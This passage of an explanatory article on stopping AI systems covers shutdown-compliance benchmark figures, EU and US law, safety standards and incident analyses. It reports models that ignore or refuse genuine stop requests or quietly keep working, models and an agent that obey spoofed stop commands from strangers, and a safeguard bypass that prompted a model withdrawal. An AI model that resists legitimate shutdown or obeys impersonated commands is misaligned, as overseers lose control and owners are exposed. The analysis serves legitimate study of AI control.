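| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
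| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

All these figures come from Terminal-Bench tasks. Without the signature check, Fable 5 ignored or refused nearly a quarter of genuine requests, but it was also very hard to fool. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed almost every genuine request, but also most of the hidden ones. A model that stops for anyone is as easy for an attacker to suspend as it is for someone who needs to repair it.

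In 77 per cent of the failures without the signature check, across both benchmarks, the model neither refused nor asked for a delay and kept working. An operator who watched only for refusals would have missed these failures.

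## Who may order a stop, and what do laws and standards require?

In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, a digital signature determined who had the right to stop the model. In ordinary use this is often unclear. If the invoice agent starts to pay the wrong suppliers, the manager can stop it, but so can the company that runs the model and the cloud company whose servers it uses. The bank can at least stop the payments, and a government might also want to order a halt. Few laws specify which of them must act, or on what evidence.

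### A stop button and a backup

The EU's AI Act covers both stopping and robustness in "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to control a water supply. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to build in a stop button or a similar procedure so that the people overseeing the system can bring it "to a halt in a safe state". Article 15 requires robustness. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that providers may achieve this through redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans.

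A requirement for redundancy can conflict with a requirement that a person be able to stop the system. Suppose an AI system controls a town's water pumps, and a second copy takes over whenever the first stops responding. If an engineer presses the stop button because the AI is overfilling a tank, the second copy may treat the halt as a fault, take over and continue overfilling the tank. If the button stops both copies, the tank is safe but the pumps have no controller. Redundancy can also hide a fault from the engineer, who then has no reason to press the button.

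A fallback of a different kind, like the simple controller in the simplex design, can satisfy both articles. The button would end the AI's control of the pumps, and float valves or staff would keep the water flowing.

The Act doesn't define a safe state, and a railway accident that Perez describes shows why a definition matters. In July 2013, an engineer parked an oil train for the night on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, with too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions directed, and the air brakes slowly lost pressure. The train rolled into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a parked train. Perez found that none of forty AI laws, standards and policies specifies the order of steps for a halt.

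### When the EU duties begin

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| System | Date by which the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and water supply | 2 December 2027 |
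| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |
| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 |

FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2027 as the previous date for products. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a law firm's summary, the Commission may limit several of the Act's requirements, including Articles 14 and 15, for some products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The Commission must identify these cases by 2 August 2027.

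The warehouse robot would come under machinery law only if its AI is a safety component. The amendments restrict that term to systems meant to prevent or reduce danger to people or property. Software that detects people in the robot's path would count, but a route planner that only saves time would not.

The high-risk rules largely exempt private companies' older systems. For example, a pump controller that a private water company installs in November 2027 will be subject to the rules only if its design later changes significantly.

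### What standards ask for

Safety standards for older machines are more precise about halting. Under ISO 13850, a single human action must trigger an emergency stop, and the stop must override all other functions. IEC 61511 covers automatic shutdown systems at chemical plants and similar sites, which use sensors and valves to bring the plant to a defined safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also triggers a shutdown. Engineers must therefore define the safe state in advance and decide which readings should trigger a shutdown.

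Standards for managing AI are less prescriptive. ISO/IEC 42001 offers guidance on rollback plans and the ability to turn features off. The voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, calls for working mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system. Microsoft's internal standard asks developers to state how long a rollback takes to reach every user's system, which is useful because a fault can continue on each system until the rollback reaches it.

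International guidance that followed a meeting of AI experts in Singapore in May 2026 is more specific about agents. It calls for operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, through controls that the agent can't tamper with. It also recommends that developers allow intervention to escalate in steps, from throttling and pausing to isolation and finally termination. For the invoice agent, that could mean limiting it to one payment an hour, then allowing none, then cutting off its access to the bank, and finally ending the program.

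Smaller interventions, such as throttling an agent instead of terminating it, can be worthwhile on weaker evidence. Suppose an alarm has a 5 per cent chance of being real, and a real fault would cost £2,000, so the expected loss is £100. Terminating the agent would cost £300 in lost work, which is more than the expected loss. Throttling it is worthwhile because it would cost £20 and reduce the expected loss by 80 per cent, or £80.

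The guidance also makes developers responsible for building the controls, and deployers, the organisations that use the agent, responsible for deciding when to intervene. Whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs must reverse the agent's effects where necessary. This is hard when the effects reach other organisations, as a duplicate payment does.

### Perez's argument

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that a stop depends on institutions as well as on a switch. His framework consists of four questions, and the answers get less clear as the technology gets more complicated.

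| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | the whole machine, at once | the process, in a set order | parts of the system, while effects elsewhere continue |
| Who may stop it? | anyone present | trained operators, regulators and courts | developer, deployer and cloud company, each for its own part |
| What evidence is enough? | a visible danger | a reading past a set threshold | mostly the company's own judgement |
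| Whose knowledge counts? | any bystander's | that of experts and officials | it is divided among developer, deployer and user |

In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

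An agent may have no single stop button. The invoice company can revoke the agent's bank password, but the agent may try another route. The model's provider can stop answering the agent's requests, but instructions already sent may still take effect. The cloud company can shut down the server, but someone can restart the agent elsewhere.

Seven of the forty instruments contain a binding requirement to stop or to be able to stop, and only three of those apply to systems in operation. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency may order an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient of the order must comply unless it has good cause not to. In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and government agencies may also require a suspension.

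The third is the EU's AI Act, which gives the stop button to the deployer's staff. No public authority may order them to press it. National authorities can have a system withdrawn or disabled under product safety rules, and the Commission can require the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, but these procedures are slower. A deployer must suspend its own use of a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, but it usually can't inspect the model and relies on the provider's instructions. Serious incidents must be reported within 2 to 15 days, and an agent could make thousands of payments in that time.

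### Does the evidence support it?

Perez had two language models, from rival companies, classify reports in a public database of AI incidents. In 972 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. In the other 241, a company, regulator or court usually decided to stop it. Only 32 were built-in technical stops.

A stop was possible but missing in 632 cases. In 506 of these, Perez concluded that the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it or make others use it. The other 126 lacked the technology.

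The 80 per cent figure depends on what counts as a stop. Uber's suspension of its test cars in 2018, after one had killed a pedestrian, counts, but a shopping mall's withdrawal of its security robots within days of one hitting a child does not, because the harm was already complete. The two cases seem very similar. Stops that prevent harm are also less likely to be recorded in a database of things that went wrong.

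The finding about legal authority is also sensitive to a single classification rule. Perez treated deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although he accepts that no technology can reliably screen them out in advance. The 506 legal gaps include 236 cases of harmful information. Counting them all as technical gaps would be an extreme assumption, but it would reduce the legal share from 80 to 43 per cent.

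Perez's own figures for agents weaken his claim that stopping is mainly a legal problem. Among the 35 agent incidents in which a stop was possible but missing, 30 lacked the technology and only 5 the legal authority. Most of the 30 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 software agents, so the database can't show what agents like the invoice payer need. Perez partly accepts that the problem is technical, since he proposes that whoever controls each part of an agent's system should have to maintain the means to stop it.

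Many stops need no new law. During the July 2026 breach, Hugging Face blocked OpenAI's agents before it knew whose they were. A bank can refuse a suspicious payment, and a company can switch off its own software. New legal powers matter most when whoever can stop a system doesn't want to, or doesn't know that anything is wrong.

### What US law allows

Perez's October 2026 survey found no US law written for AI that lets the government halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in its current form in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents. They must report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither law lets the officials who receive these reports stop the model. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September recommends controls and audits but does not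 mention halting.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take such measures after a defined type of incident. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company could then go to court.

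The bill is considerably better than a duty to report alone, but the power to order a halt begins only after an incident, which may be too late if an agent acts quickly. The bill also sets no time limit on a halt and no conditions for ending it.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and every derivative they controlled. It would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, which means counting C as well as L in the halting rule.

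### Withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government brought about a halt in June 2026 by using export controls. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to selected organisations, such as cyber-defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no way to sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

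The government pointed to a demonstrated way to bypass the safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law.

Access returned in stages. Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the method, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the withdrawal. The case supports Perez on authority, because the government had to use an export law to deal with a flaw in a safeguard. It also shows the value of technical preparation. Anthropic could have complied without cutting off Americans if it had had a reliable way to separate users, and it might have needed only a few days if a filter had been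 ready.

It is hard to judge whether the halt was justified. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and few customers can have come to depend on it in that time, so C was fairly low. But if Anthropic was right that other models could do the same things, the halt prevented little harm, so L was low too.

Developers also stop work on their own initiative. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, while other development continued. The published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover delays to development or release, but none provides for halting a model already in use. A company can still do this without a written commitment, as Anthropic did when it withdrew two models, but customers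 can't predict when it will.

### Who may restart the system?

Aviation has a clearer procedure for ending a halt. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before anyone had established the cause. The order set no date for the fleet's return. The regulator lifted the ban 20 months later, once it had specified the repairs each aircraft needed before flying again.

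No AI law in Perez's survey specifies who may authorise a restart or what evidence they need. He proposes that each emergency order give reasons, state the conditions for resuming and name who may certify that the company has met them. Affected companies would get a prompt review, and the order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still necessary.

That expiry date departs from the aviation model he admires. If the agency missed the deadline, a dangerous system could restart without repair. Without an expiry date, though, a mistaken order could last until the company proves that its system is safe. Expiry seems right for an order based on an early alarm, when p is low. Once investigators have confirmed a fault, the halt should last until someone has checked the repair.

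### Who pays for a mistaken stop?

A mistaken stop can keep doing harm after it ends. After an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a similar order. Rigs left the Gulf, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites an estimate that the region lost about 60,000 jobs.

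Laws on halting AI mostly leave open who would pay for such losses, which affects how people apply the halting rule. A government that pays nothing for a mistaken halt has little reason to count C in full. A company bears most of C, but people outside it may bear much of L, so it will tend to keep its system running too long. Compensating companies for mistaken orders would make officials more careful, though it might also make them hesitate when a halt is urgent.

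### Malicious stops

One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each on average. In a test of AI agents, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent obeyed, deleted its files and gave him its administrator rights.

Perez therefore wants a mechanism outside the agent to check who sent a stop command and whether they had the authority. But strict checks shut out bystanders. In one of his scenarios, an agent lets an oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. He recommends that physical equipment have a manual control that anyone can use.

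The two proposals are compatible if the checks on who may order a stop are stricter where a false stop would do more harm. Anyone should be able to turn off an oven, because a false stop only spoils a meal, but a stranger should not be able to shut down a hospital's records. On modern trains, a passenger's alarm between stations alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform. A company could similarly let any employee pause an agent's new payments for ten minutes while a manager decides what to do, but require proof of identity to delete the agent's files or restart it.

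Attackers may also target the stop mechanism. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software that could reprogram the controllers responsible for shutting the plant down safely. They discovered it only because it had accidentally triggered a shutdown.
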